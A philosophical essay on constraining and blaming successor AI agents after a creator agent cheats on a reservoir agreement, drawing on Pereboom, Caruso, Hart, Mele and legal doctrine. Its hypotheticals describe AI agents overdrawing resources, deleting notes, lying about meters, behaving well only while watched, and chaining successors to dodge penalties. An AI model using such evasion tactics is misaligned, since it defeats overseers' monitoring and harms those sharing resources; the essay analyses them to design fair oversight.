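Sometimes the creator gains something that nobody can take back. If it overdrew water to save a valley's orchards in a drought, the trees have already absorbed the water by April. Goodin and Barry would ask for the cash value of the benefit to whoever received it, but a successor in another business received none. A bond can still deter this creator if it has other uses for the money. But the bond must be worth more to the creator than the orchards are, and the neighbour may badly underestimate how much the creator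 values them.

Very large harms are mainly a problem for compensation. Suppose that taking the extra 50 units could crack the dam and do damage worth a million. A bond of 180 would pay for almost none of this, but it would still deter a creator that stood to gain only 100 by cheating, because the bond needed to deter deliberate cheating depends on the size of the gain rather than the harm. The bond would not make the same agent careful about accidents, because the agent would count a cracked dam as a loss of only 180. When the gain is also very large, or detection is very unlikely, the bond needed may be more than any agent could raise.

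Agents without assets are the hardest to deal with. The neighbour can refuse to let them draw water, but this also keeps out honest agents that have just started. An agent might persuade someone richer to guarantee its bond for a fee, and the guarantor would then have a reason to watch it. But these arrangements all require someone to control access to the reservoir. An agent that can draw water without anyone's permission will not have lodged a bond or bought insurance. If it then spends the proceeds and builds its own replacement, the neighbour has nothing to recover and nobody else to charge.

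## Constraining a successor without treating it as blameworthy

Even if the neighbour can recover nothing for January and February, it still has to share the reservoir with whoever runs the pumps in April. It could fit a valve that closes at 100 units, or read the meter every week. These precautions would guard against what the successor might do in May, and the neighbour could have reason to take them even if it knew the successor had never done anything wrong. A driver who develops epilepsy may have to stop driving for a time, although nobody blames them for the illness.

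The creator's cheating still matters, but only as evidence of what the successor might do. A doctor who learns that a patient's brother has tuberculosis may test the patient without holding the patient responsible for the brother's illness. An equally risky agent with an honest creator should therefore get the same valve. A neighbour that would fit the valve only to a cheat's successor is responding to something besides danger.

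### The quarantine model

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have developed a theory of such limits for human offenders. Both believe that our actions ultimately result from factors beyond our control, so nobody deserves to suffer for what they have done. They still have to explain what a society may do about dangerous people. Their answer is useful here because, on almost any view, a successor that had no choice in the wrongdoing does not deserve to suffer for it.

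Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, begins with the right of self-defence. We may harm an attacker to protect ourselves or others, but only as much as we need to. In his example, a householder may knock out an intruder who is trying to kill him. But if the householder manages to tie the intruder up, it would be wrong to knock him out as well, even if the householder had threatened to. A state that has caught an offender is in much the same position, and the least harmful way to protect other people is usually to keep the offender away from them.

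The comparison with disease is meant to show that constraining a successor doesn't depend on blaming it. A society may quarantine a child who caught a deadly virus before she was born. Caruso argues in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model* that if we may confine carriers who are not responsible for being infectious, we may for similar reasons detain dangerous criminals who are not responsible for their crimes.

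The quarantine comparison also limits what we may do to them. Caruso's "principle of least infringement" requires the least restrictive measure that will protect the public. A milder disease doesn't justify full quarantine, and a tendency to commit minor crimes might justify only some monitoring. Just as we should try to cure a carrier we confine, we should try to rehabilitate an offender we detain. If rehabilitation fails, we may keep detaining him, but we may not make his life worse than safety requires. Pereboom suggests that these duties may be stronger when the person does not deserve to be confined.

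Caruso also thinks confinement, like quarantine, should be reserved for cases where prevention has failed. The agents at the reservoir should therefore first ask why they read the meters only once every three months.

The comparison is weakest where the danger depends on a choice, since a successor that is able to overdraw may decide not to, while a virus can spread whatever its carrier decides. Critics of the model fear that it would let the state lock up people who have committed no crime. Pereboom is sympathetic to a limit proposed by the legal scholar Michael Corrado, which would require the state to show that a dangerous person who can respond to reasons currently intends to do harm before detaining them.

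Corrado suggests testing this limit on the case of Prosenjit Poddar, who told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman. The therapist tried to have him detained, but a supervisor overruled the therapist, and Poddar killed the woman. The Supreme Court of California held the therapist's employer liable for failing to warn her. Pereboom thinks she should not have had to protect herself from someone with a demonstrable intention to kill her. At the reservoir, the neighbour would have comparable evidence if the successor had read the creator's notes and set a date to start overdrawing. Without such evidence, Corrado's limit would probably rule out shutting the successor down, though it might still allow a valve.

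### Wootton's proposal and Hart's objection

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, wanted criminal courts to concentrate on preventing the next offence. Courts generally ask whether a defendant had a guilty mind (*mens rea*) before they convict. Matravers and Cocoru, in *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility*, explain that Wootton thought this was the wrong time to ask. She thought a conviction should show only that the defendant had done the prohibited act, and that the court should consider the defendant's state of mind afterwards, when deciding how to prevent a repeat.

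She argued that a law meant to prevent harm should not ignore accidental harm, since an incompetent driver can kill a man just as a deliberate stabbing can. She also believed that courts cannot reliably distinguish people who could not control themselves from people who simply did not, because in some cases the main evidence of a mental disorder was the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Hart agreed with Wootton that the law should aim to reduce crime, but he thought fairness limits how it may do so, and he defended the requirement that people have a fair opportunity to obey. He also saw a practical difficulty with attempts, since often only the intention distinguishes a failed attempt from an innocent act. He expected convictions to deter less if they no longer expressed society's condemnation, a view Wootton considered naive. On mental disorder, he answered that courts look at much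 more than the crime. But he doubted that juries could make much sense of evidence about whether a disordered defendant could have controlled himself. He proposed leaving such questions until after conviction, when the court would mainly consider the defendant's present condition. Matravers and Cocoru think Hart's argument was stronger overall, but they regard this proposal as a striking concession.

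Under Wootton's approach, the neighbour would not have to decide whether the successor is to blame. But her courts would act only after someone had committed an offence, and the successor has committed none. Matravers and Cocoru note that her reasons for waiting seem to have been mainly practical. Acting earlier would create an impossible amount of work, and a crime is the best evidence that someone needs to be stopped. Neither reason would rule out constraining a successor if the neighbour had other good evidence that it needed to be stopped.

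Hart's objection is therefore serious, because the successor had no opportunity to avoid the valve. It is less serious than his objection to a fine if the valve comes off after a few months of honest use. The successor then has some control over what happens to it, whereas no later good behaviour can spare it from paying 300 for January.

The condition for removing the valve should also match the reason for having it. Wootton imagined a severely depressed thief and asked whether treatment would have succeeded if it produced a happy thief or a depressed honest citizen. If the valve is there because of the risk of overdrawing, the neighbour should remove it once that risk has gone, even if the successor feels no shame about what its creator did.

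### Standards for constraining a successor AI

Pereboom and Caruso write about humans, but the table shows one way to adapt their limits to an AI that has taken over from a cheat. For an AI that does not run pumps, less access might mean withholding passwords or certain tools, and closer monitoring might mean recording every action.

| Constraint | Evidence of present danger | When to review it | Compensation |
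|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring, such as weekly readings | The creator cheated, and the successor has similar code or the same opportunities | Every three months | The cost of the readings |
| Less access, such as a valve or a second signature on the account | Signs that it might use this access to cheat, such as keeping the part of the code that planned the scheme | Every month | Any lawful income it loses |
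| A trial period before it gets full control | Serious doubt about its aims that a few months of observation could reduce | At a date fixed in advance | Income lost through the delay |
| A bar on making further successors | Evidence that it is preparing another escape | Every month, and whenever it needs a repair | The cost of delayed repairs and improvements |

The neighbour should bear the burden of proof in every row, because it is imposing the constraint. Pereboom argues that anyone who harms another person needs especially strong grounds for believing the harm is justified. The more a constraint harms the successor, the stronger the evidence for it must be. A credible suspicion may be enough to justify weekly meter readings. A bar on making successors needs much stronger evidence, because an agent that cannot replace or rewrite itself may be unable to correct its own faults. A milder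 rule would let the agent build a successor if it gave notice and let someone read the meter first.

The neighbour could reasonably ask the successor to cooperate, for instance by showing an independent inspector its code and any notes from its creator. If the successor refused without a good reason, the neighbour could count that against it. But the successor should not have to prove that it will never cheat, since no agent could prove that.

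At each review, the neighbour should have to show that the successor is still dangerous. Otherwise a constraint that began with good evidence could continue just because nobody ended it. Repeating January's readings would not be enough, because they will be the same in ten years whether or not the successor is still dangerous.

The successor should be compensated because it bears a burden for the safety of others. The neighbour need not pay all of the compensation, since every agent that draws water benefits. If the creator posted a bond and forfeited it, the third party holding the bond could use the money to pay for the readings and compensate the successor.

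### A sincere successor that cannot prove it

Suppose the successor at the reservoir is sincere, but its creator deleted all its notes before the change. The successor's code closely resembles the creator's, and an inspector can't tell whether the part that planned the cheating is gone. Suppose also that, in the past, one in four agents that took over from a cheat also cheated, while the rest were honest.

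If the neighbour does nothing, it faces a one-in-four chance of losing 50 units of water a month, an expected loss of 12.5. Shutting the pumps would prevent this, but an honest successor would then lose 100 a month in sales. A valve set at 100 units would prevent the same loss and hardly affect an honest successor, which did not intend to take more. Under the principle of least infringement, the neighbour may therefore fit the valve but may not shut the pumps. Three in four of the successors that get a valve will not have needed one. Pereboom points out that we already accept something similar when the police arrest suspects on reasonable but inconclusive evidence, knowing that some are innocent.

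At the first review, the meter shows that the successor has taken 100 units every month, but with the valve on, a cheat would have done the same. The evidence is the same as it was in April, and it won't have changed after a year. If the successor had to prove its sincerity, it would never get the valve off. The neighbour can truthfully say that the chance of cheating is still one in four.

The neighbour can learn more only by loosening the constraint. Suppose it removes the valve and reads the meter in some months without saying which. A dishonest successor overdraws in half of the months in which it might be caught. Of a hundred successors, 25 are dishonest, and about half of those will fail the first reading. Among all the successors that pass, the dishonest share falls to one in seven, then to one in 13 after a second clean reading and one in 25 after a third. The neighbour risks losing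 50 units in a bad month, but it can ask for the water back. A successor that fails a reading has now done something wrong itself.

A dishonest successor could defeat this test by behaving well until the trial ended. If every dishonest successor did this, even a hundred clean readings would be no evidence of honesty. The neighbour could respond by permanently subjecting all agents, including itself, to a small chance of a reading. A successor that behaves well whenever someone might be watching would then do no harm, and a sincere successor would no longer face a special rule because of its creator.

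By the third clean reading, any special constraint is hard to justify. If the valve jammed in May and the successor lost 25 in lawful sales, it should get the 25 back, since the neighbour fitted the valve for its own protection.

### Smilansky's objection

The philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that this kind of compensation would ruin the law's deterrent effect. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), he accepts that people who deny desert might still be allowed to confine wrongdoers, but he thinks they would have to replace punishment with "funishment". If prisoners don't deserve to lose their freedom, society must compensate them by making confinement very pleasant. He once compared the required standard to that of a five-star hotel. Such a prison would deter hardly anyone, and some people might commit crimes to get in. He presents this as a *reductio*, an argument for rejecting a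 view because it leads to an absurd result.

In *Skepticism and Sanction*, Levy (2012) denies that people who reject desert must compensate prisoners in full. He adds that full compensation would cost much less than Smilansky supposes, and that the whole system might be cheaper than the present one. In *Less Blame, Less Crime?*, he argues that punishing fewer people, and much less harshly, would probably have better social consequences than long prison sentences do.

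Pereboom replied that society owes prisoners decent conditions and help returning to ordinary life, which is much less than luxury. Smilansky answered that even a two-star hotel would not deter enough. Pereboom then pointed to Norway and its neighbours, which have comfortable prisons but much less crime and reoffending than the United States. He acknowledged that the reasons for the difference are complex, so the comparison doesn't show that comfortable prisons reduce crime.

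Vilhauer (2024), in *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, thinks the Norwegian example misses the point, because even a comfortable prison takes away a great deal of freedom. A prisoner who did not deserve this might be owed a large trust fund on release, and a large enough fund would give people a reason to commit crimes. Vilhauer describes the same problem with quarantine, where payments to people in isolation could become so large that healthy young people would infect themselves to collect them. Someone has to limit the payments, and needs a moral reason to do so.

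Pereboom's other reply is to add fines and short prison sentences. He thinks that if we may restrain an offender to prevent further offences, we may also impose a somewhat heavier penalty to deter other people, as long as the offender can still live a reasonably good life. He defends this partly by analogy. If Alice and Bob tear down part of Zoë's garden fence, she may make them rebuild it without asking the innocent Chloë and Dan to help, even if Alice and Bob don't deserve to suffer. Offenders similarly weaken everyone's protection against crime, so they may owe something towards restoring it.

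This reply does not apply to the successor, which is in Chloë's position because it never damaged the fence. A dishonest successor might owe a penalty once it had cheated, but a sincere one would not. In the reservoir case, defenders of constraint would have to rely on bonds and recovered gains to deter the creator.

Smilansky's objection is also weaker in the reservoir case than in the prison case, because the successor's loss is easy to calculate. A valve on its pump costs it perhaps 25 in sales, whereas nobody knows what sum would make up for a prisoner's lost years of freedom. Full compensation becomes expensive only if the neighbour shuts the successor down or stops it from making repairs for a long time, and that expense would give the neighbour a good reason to look for a milder constraint.

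### Whether constraint deters creators

Pereboom thinks a state should normally be open about whom it detains and why. Some people will then decide not to offend because they know that offenders lose their freedom. He calls this effect "free general deterrence", because it is a side effect of measures the state may already take in self-defence. He doubts it would be enough to stop crimes such as embezzlement, which well-off people commit after weighing the risks.

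The constraints would also have little effect on the reservoir creator. On the earlier figures, with the coin deciding whether anyone reads the meters, a creator that escapes through a successor keeps 90. Suppose the constraints that follow a bad reading cost the successor 40 in lawful income. A creator that cares about its successor as much as itself expects to lose 20 and still gains 70. To deter this creator, the constraints would have to cost the successor more than 180, far more than protecting the water requires. If the successor receives the full 40 in compensation, the creator expects to gain 90 again. If it receives 60, cheating becomes slightly more attractive than it was without constraints, as Smilansky would predict.

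Constraining a successor can deter a scheme that depends on the successor continuing it, but does little to deter one whose profit comes before the change. Suppose a creator would spend 150 on a hidden pipe that brings in 100 before the change and 300 afterwards, and that it values its successor's income as its own. It would gain 250. If it knows that the successor of any cheat will get a valve in April that stops the later income, it expects to lose 50 and has no reason to lay the pipe. Compensating the successor for the constraint would not weaken the deterrent, because nobody owes the successor anything for a lost opportunity to cheat.

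After three clean readings, the neighbour might be tempted to put the valve back for another six months so that other agents would notice and be more strongly deterred. It could no longer appeal to self-defence, since the successor poses little danger, and it would be using the successor to influence others. If punishment must express condemnation, a neighbour that openly called the successor innocent would be imposing a penalty rather than a punishment. But the objection to using the successor as a means would still apply, just as it does to the 300.

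Vilhauer argues that even the deterrence that Pereboom treats as a side effect can need a justification. He imagines a prison warden who believes he has no right to use prisoners to deter others, then discovers that the conditions in his prison are deterring people. If the warden could improve the conditions but doesn't because he wants to keep that effect, he needs a justification. The neighbour would need one too if it refused to pay the successor 25 in compensation because paying might encourage other creators.

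Vilhauer bases his own justification on the rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society but each assumed they would be among those convicted. He thinks they would accept prisons just unpleasant enough to keep society from collapsing into lawlessness. Agents choosing rules for the reservoir could similarly each assume they would be the successor of a cheat. They would probably accept the valve. They would probably also accept limiting compensation to the successor's actual losses if larger payments would encourage so much cheating that the reservoir ran dry. They would have little reason to accept the extra six months when weekly readings or a bond would protect the water while burdening them less. *Deterrence and Self-Defence* makes the related point that there may be no alternative to containing someone who has become dangerous, but governments usually have fairly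 harmless ways to stop other people from turning to crime.

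## Whether a successor built to carry out its creator's plan shares the blame

The arguments so far have mostly concerned an innocent successor. But a successor might knowingly continue its creator's plan, or it might do so unknowingly, for example by delivering water from a tank that the creator filled by cheating.

Either successor could be to blame for the overdrawing in January and February, or only for what it does itself, or for nothing. Some philosophers doubt that agents are responsible for doing what somebody designed them to do. If those philosophers are right, even the knowing successor may not be to blame for the water it takes in April, because its creator built it to take that water.

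### Ernie and the goddess

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and laws of nature allow only one future, which she can work out. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman named Mary, arranging its atoms so that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides that a certain act would be best, and performs it, causing the event Diana wanted.

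Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, sets out the argument that Mele builds on this story:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way anyone else's does.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

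Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases, described in De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In each, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill White. In the first case, neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to think, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee the killing. In the second, they have programmed him in advance to reason this way. In the third, he grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe, and nobody planned anything. Pereboom argues that no case differs from the next in any way that matters to Plum's responsibility, so if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the fourth. He thinks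 the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

The knowing successor is in much the same position as Ernie. Suppose the creator built it in March to value profit above its promises, knowing that it would take 150 units in April. If these arguments succeed, the successor is not to blame for taking them, but in a deterministic universe neither is the creator, because something shaped its character too. A neighbour that wants to excuse the successor and still blame the creator has to find a difference between designed agents and ordinary ones, but both arguments depend on there being no such difference.

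### Agents that can weigh reasons

In Fischer's version of the story, John and Mary's contraception fails and Mary gives birth to Ernie, who thirty years later performs the same act after the same careful thought. Fischer is inclined to call Ernie responsible, as long as his way of deciding is his own and responds suitably to reasons. Fischer then supposes that the parents wanted a baby, or wanted one with particular qualities, or even conceived when they did because they believed Ernie would then perform this very act. He cannot see how any of these intentions could make Ernie less responsible thirty years later, and if they don't, Diana's shouldn't either.

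Fischer doesn't think this proves that Ernie is responsible, because anyone who starts with Diana can reason just as well in the other direction. He calls the result a stalemate. The philosopher Michael McKenna argues similarly that an open-minded person should be unsure whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary case. If the four cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should be equally unsure about the case with the button.

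On Fischer's view, the neighbour should look at how the successor decides. Suppose the successor learns in April that the town is about to run out of water. If it would then stop at 100 units, that is some evidence that it can respond to reasons, and that taking 150 in an ordinary month is its own doing. If it would keep pumping whatever it learned, it is more like a tool, and the pumping is less its own doing.

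People may also excuse Ernie because they are focused on blaming Diana. The same could happen at the reservoir, where the creator is so clearly at fault that its successor may look like a mere tool. But one party's blame doesn't reduce another's, and two burglars who plan a break-in together can each be fully to blame for it. Blaming a manipulator also can't explain every such excuse, because some cases have no manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman whose character changes overnight in a freak electromagnetic storm, and who kills her neighbour the next day.

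The philosopher Patrick Todd considers a case in which God designs a universe knowing that Ernie will kill a man called Jones for selfish reasons. It would be strange for God to blame Ernie afterwards, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't to blame. De Marco and Cyr also report Matt King's reply that there is something especially wrong with God doing the blaming. If Ernie were simply blameless, blame from anyone would be equally out of place. King's reply fits the reservoir case well. The creator could hardly complain about a successor it built to overdraw, but that objection doesn't apply to the neighbour, who had no part in the design.

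### Whether the successor's history matters

Another of Mele's examples challenges the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that how someone came to have their motives makes no difference to how freely they act on them. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he deliberately trained himself out of his remaining scruples. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until, one night, psychologists erase her values and implant Chuck's. The next day she kills a neighbour. Chuck and Sally now have the same values, but many people would blame only Chuck.

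One explanation is what De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, calls a bypassing view. Sally acquired her new values in a way that bypassed her control over her own mental life. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, this control includes the capacity to assess one's values critically and to endorse and sustain them. If a hacker rewrote an honest agent at the reservoir overnight, that agent would be like Sally. A creator that removed its own last scruples would be like Chuck, provided enough psychological continuity remained, because it chose the change.

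An agent built from scratch is harder to excuse in this way, because it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. De Marco contrasts bypassing views with manipulator-focused ones, on which the important difference is whether there was a manipulator. These could excuse the new successor, since its creator planned what it would do. But they might also have the odd result that an identical agent would be to blame for taking the same 50 units if it had become dishonest through an accident in its training.

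*Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a reply to Mele's book on such cases, *Manipulated Agents*, favours a positive condition on an agent's history over a negative one. A negative condition rules out certain events, such as Sally's operation, while a positive condition requires something to have happened, perhaps a period in which the agent came to treat its motives as its own. A successor might fail a positive condition an hour after being switched on and meet it later. But if new agents were blameless for their first few weeks, a dishonest agent could keep replacing itself before that period ended.

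Even if Ernie is fully responsible for what he does, he isn't responsible for what Diana did before he was born. At most, these replies could show that the successor is to blame for its own conduct.

### Instruments and accomplices

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, an adult who gets a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs is generally guilty, and the child is not. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that someone who programs a sophisticated AI to break the law might be in the adult's position. The doctrine applies only if the person behind the scheme intended the prohibited result or knew that the innocent agent would bring it about.

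The unknowing successor fits this description. The creator filled the tank by cheating, expected the successor to sell the water, and hid the cheating from it. If anyone is to blame for those sales, it is the creator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which AI agents hire people online for small jobs that may turn out to be parts of a crime. One advertisement on such a platform asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a door in Barcelona. If the delivery had been a signal to burglars, the person making it would probably not have known. Krook thinks that the liability of people who take such jobs should normally depend on what they know, but would make them strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. By the same reasoning, a successor that found a full tank during a drought might have to ask where the water came from.

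The knowing successor looks more like an accomplice. As Krook explains, an accessory in English law must encourage or assist a crime and intend to do so. Very little encouragement is enough. If a man tells a husband that he is going to kill the husband's wife, and the husband answers "oh goody", the Court of Appeal would count that as enough. But the husband has to say it before the murder, and saying it the next day would not make him an accomplice. The successor first heard of the scheme in March, after the extra water had gone, so it can't have encouraged or assisted anything in January.

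However, complicity can make the creator answerable for what the successor does. The creator designed and equipped the successor to overdraw in April, so if the successor is capable of guilt, the creator is its accomplice.

### Approving of a wrong afterwards

Many legal systems have a separate offence for knowingly helping a criminal escape justice. American federal law generally limits the penalty to half the maximum for the original crime. A successor that knows what its creator did and deletes the creator's notes, or tells the neighbour that the meter is broken, has done something similar. If it knowingly keeps the 100, it resembles someone who commits the separate crime of receiving stolen goods. A court would not say that the helper or the receiver committed the original theft.

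One might argue from ratification that the successor is to blame for January as well. If an employee buys a pump without permission and the employer, knowing the facts, accepts the purchase, the law treats the employer as having authorised it from the beginning. Perhaps a successor that reads the notes and approves has ratified the cheating.

But a party can generally ratify an act done on its behalf only if it existed at the time. In *Kelner v Baxter*, an English case of 1866, the founders of a hotel company ordered wine for it before forming it, and the court held that the company could not ratify the order later. American courts sometimes allow a new company to adopt such a contract, but the contract binds the company only from the date of adoption. Ratification also applies mainly to contracts and civil claims, and criminal courts do not usually treat later approval of a crime as taking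 part in it.

We blame people for acts they chose or could have prevented. The successor's approval in March may show that it would have cheated in January if it had been there, but it had no effect on how much water anyone took. If approval were enough, a historian who admired a massacre would be guilty of murder. If the successor acts on its approval, by hiding the overdrawing or resuming it, it is to blame for that new wrong, which dates from March at the earliest. Similarly, American courts do not usually convict someone who joins a conspiracy late of crimes the others had already completed.

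A chain of knowing successors could take advantage of this. Suppose each agent overdraws by 50 units for two months, builds a replacement and shuts down, and the replacement takes exactly 100 units until the meter reading is over. At every reading, the agent at the pumps has taken only its share, so the neighbour cannot blame it for overdrawing. After ten quarters the agents have made 1,000 between them. The neighbour could still penalise each successor for helping to hide what the previous one did, perhaps by the same 300. This would be harder if the successors merely kept quiet, because the law rarely punishes silence alone.

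### Punishing an AI directly

All this assumes that an artificial successor can be guilty. Abbott and Sarch open with a program called Random Darknet Shopper, which artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. Abbott and Sarch are most interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, where a machine in effect commits a crime and nobody can identify a guilty human. In their example, a program that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die even though the programmers took reasonable care.

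Punishing the program, for instance by destroying or reprogramming it, could deter people who develop, own or use such systems, because they would lose something valuable. It might also reassure victims that society takes the harm seriously. Abbott and Sarch do not expect punishment to deter other AI systems, which in 2019 were not designed to respond to criminal penalties.

One objection is that most crimes require a guilty mind and a program has none. Courts could attribute a developer's state of mind to an AI, as they already attribute an employee's to a company, though this helps little when no developer was at fault. Legislators could also create strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind. These normally still require a voluntary act, but the law could avoid that requirement by giving AI systems a duty to prevent certain harms and punishing any failure to do so.

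Their most speculative answer defines intention and knowledge for AI through behaviour. A system intends an outcome if it looks for ways to make that outcome more likely and adjusts its actions accordingly. It knows a fact if, for example, it relies on the fact and changes its plans when the fact turns out to be false. Under these definitions, the neighbour could tell the two successors apart by announcing a surprise meter reading for May. A successor that was knowingly overdrawing would cut back at once, while one that was only following a schedule would carry on.

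Critics also doubt that a program can be culpable if it cannot weigh reasons. Abbott and Sarch reply that criminal culpability consists in behavior that shows too little regard for legally protected interests. A program that can take people's interests and legal requirements into account, but acts as though they hardly mattered, could meet this standard without being morally responsible.

Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that an AI cannot deserve to suffer by arguing that AI systems are not conscious and have no well-being, so the rule against punishing anyone more than they deserve does not protect them. Punishing an AI might still harm its innocent owners, as fining a company harms its shareholders. But if Abbott and Sarch are right, their argument proves more than defenders of successor liability need, because a successor with no interests is not wronged when the neighbour takes the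 300, whether it is guilty or innocent. The only remaining question is who else loses money. Abbott and Sarch accept that their answer would change if an AI could feel pleasure and pain.

They decide against punishing AI because it would require major legal changes, including some form of legal personhood, and could encourage the belief that AI systems have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with more civil liability. Krook also considers holding AI agents responsible and finds the idea unsatisfying in practice.

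### What a successor would need in order to be to blame

To be blameworthy in the legal sense that Abbott and Sarch describe, the successor would have to keep track of what it was doing, recognise that the agreement forbade it, and be able to change course for that reason. Moral blame probably requires more. The successor might have to understand why the limit matters to its neighbour, and some theories that tie responsibility to an agent's history would also require it to have had time to examine its own aims. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have to be conscious. If blame is partly meant to make a wrongdoer feel guilty, there is little point in blaming one that cannot feel anything.

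The ability to refuse comes in degrees. According to De Marco and Cyr, Montminy and Tinney think that Plum is less to blame when the neuroscientists press the button, because they have made it harder for him to do the right thing. He would refrain from killing in only a few situations close to his own. Suppose one successor at the reservoir would keep to the limit in 60 out of 100 slightly different Aprils, and another in only five. On this view, the second is less to blame if it overdraws. Manwaring (2019), in *Capacity and Culpability*, argues that the criminal law should not convict offenders out of proportion to their culpability, so it should take account of any incapacity that reduces their culpability.

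### Four successors compared

Suppose the creator leaves one of four possible successors in charge. Each has the same pumps, the same 100 from the sales, and the same schedule, which calls for 150 units in April, and the pumps deliver all 150. Two successors have read the creator's notes and know about the cheating. The other two have a forged copy of the agreement that puts the limit at 150. In each pair, one successor can change the schedule, but the other can't because the creator has locked it, so the pumps run whatever that successor does.

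| Successor | Blame for January and February | Blame for the extra 50 in April | Creator's part in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, can refuse | None | Full | Accomplice |
| Knows, cannot refuse | None | None for the pumping, but some if it could have warned the neighbour | Sole wrongdoer |
| Does not know, can refuse | None | None, unless it ignored clear signs of the real limit | Uses an innocent agent |
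| Does not know, cannot refuse | None | None | Sole wrongdoer |

The neighbour may ask all four for the 100 and for the extra water, because neither claim depends on blame. It may take the 300 as punishment only from the successor that knew and could have refused, and only for April. The two with locked schedules may need a valve more than the others do, even though they are the least to blame.

A lock might penalize refusal without preventing it. The knowing successor has almost no excuse if it could break the lock by giving up 10 in sales. But if breaking the lock would erase its memory, it has something like the defence of duress, which courts allow to people who commit crimes under serious threats.

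Suppose the lock operates only if the successor tries to reduce the flow, and the successor never tries because it wants the money. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone who acts for their own reasons can be responsible even if, unknown to them, something would have stopped them from doing otherwise. If he was right, this successor is as much to blame as one with no lock.

A creator that wants the overdrawing to continue would do best not to build the successor in the first row, because only that successor can owe the penalty. Krook notes that the mastermind in a heist film often tells the rest of the team only what they need to know. If penalties depend on what successors know and can refuse, creators likewise have a reason to keep them uninformed by forging the agreement, or unable to refuse by locking the schedule. The creator is also to blame for the forgery or the lock, but it is gone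 by April.

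## Whether to carry out the threat against a successor that has reformed

Suppose the neighbour announced in January that successors would pay their creators' penalties, but the creator cheated anyway and built a cooperative successor. At the end of March the coin lands heads, and the meter shows the overdrawing. The neighbour must now decide whether to carry out its threat. Taking the 300 won't put any water back or change what the creator did, and the successor that pays will be one that keeps agreements.

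The neighbour may still want the money, but suppose the agents have left the decision to a judge who cares equally about both of them. Collecting the 300 would only move it from one agent to the other, and would cost the judge 20. Unless other agents are watching, the judge does best in April by not collecting, and the creator could have worked this out in January.

### Why a creator might not believe the threat

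Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best once people have acted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government will want to protect their houses with dams. People who foresee this will build, and the government will have to pay for the dams. The dams are worth having once the houses exist, so the government isn't being short-sighted, but by then it is too late to influence whether anyone builds.

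Criminal penalties raise the same difficulty. *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons 2002) points out that most economic models of law enforcement assume the government will carry out whatever it threatens. If collecting a fine costs even a little and brings the government no benefit, the government won't collect it after the crime, and the criminal knows this. *Time-Consistent Criminal Sanctions* (Boadway, Marceau and Marchand 1994) finds that an authority facing a single round of crime deters all of it if the authority can commit to a maximum sanction. An authority that can't commit imposes a minimal sanction and deters nobody.

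Cheating can be profitable even if the creator isn't certain that the judge will relent. On the earlier figures, a creator that cares about its successor as much as itself gains 90 by cheating and expects to lose 150 under full liability. If the judge collects from sincere successors only some of the time, that expected loss shrinks in proportion. Cheating becomes profitable once the chance that the judge will collect after a bad reading falls below 60%.

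An honest successor also gives the judge the best reason to relent, since there is no need to stop it from cheating again. Public opinion may also favor leniency. Bentham wrote in *The Rationale of Punishment* that punishing an offender's innocent family arouses pity and weakens respect for the law.

The threat is more believable if the enforcer gains from carrying it out. In Emons's model, the government keeps the fines, so it has a reason to collect them. The neighbour has the same reason if it receives the 300, but it would have just as much reason to collect from an agent it had wrongly identified as a successor. Boadway and colleagues find that when crimes recur, an authority can do better by building a reputation. If a pardon in April would lead even one other agent to take an extra 100 units, saving the 20 might be a mistake.

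Kydland and Prescott recommend fixed rules over case-by-case decisions. *Popular information*, a summary on the Nobel Prize website, says that such rules can leave governments too little room to deal with unexpected events. It adds that later research on monetary policy focused on reforming the institutions that make the decisions. The agents at the reservoir could similarly appoint a judge known for imposing the penalties it has announced. This would make the threat credible, but it wouldn't show that the judge ought to carry it out.

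### Intending to do something wrong

Perhaps the neighbour could sincerely intend in January to do something that would be wrong in April. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argues that such an intention can be right. He imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably detect a bluff. The country knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might destroy the human race, so retaliating would be wrong if the attack came. Kavka concludes that forming the intention would still be right, because it would probably prevent the attack without harming anyone.

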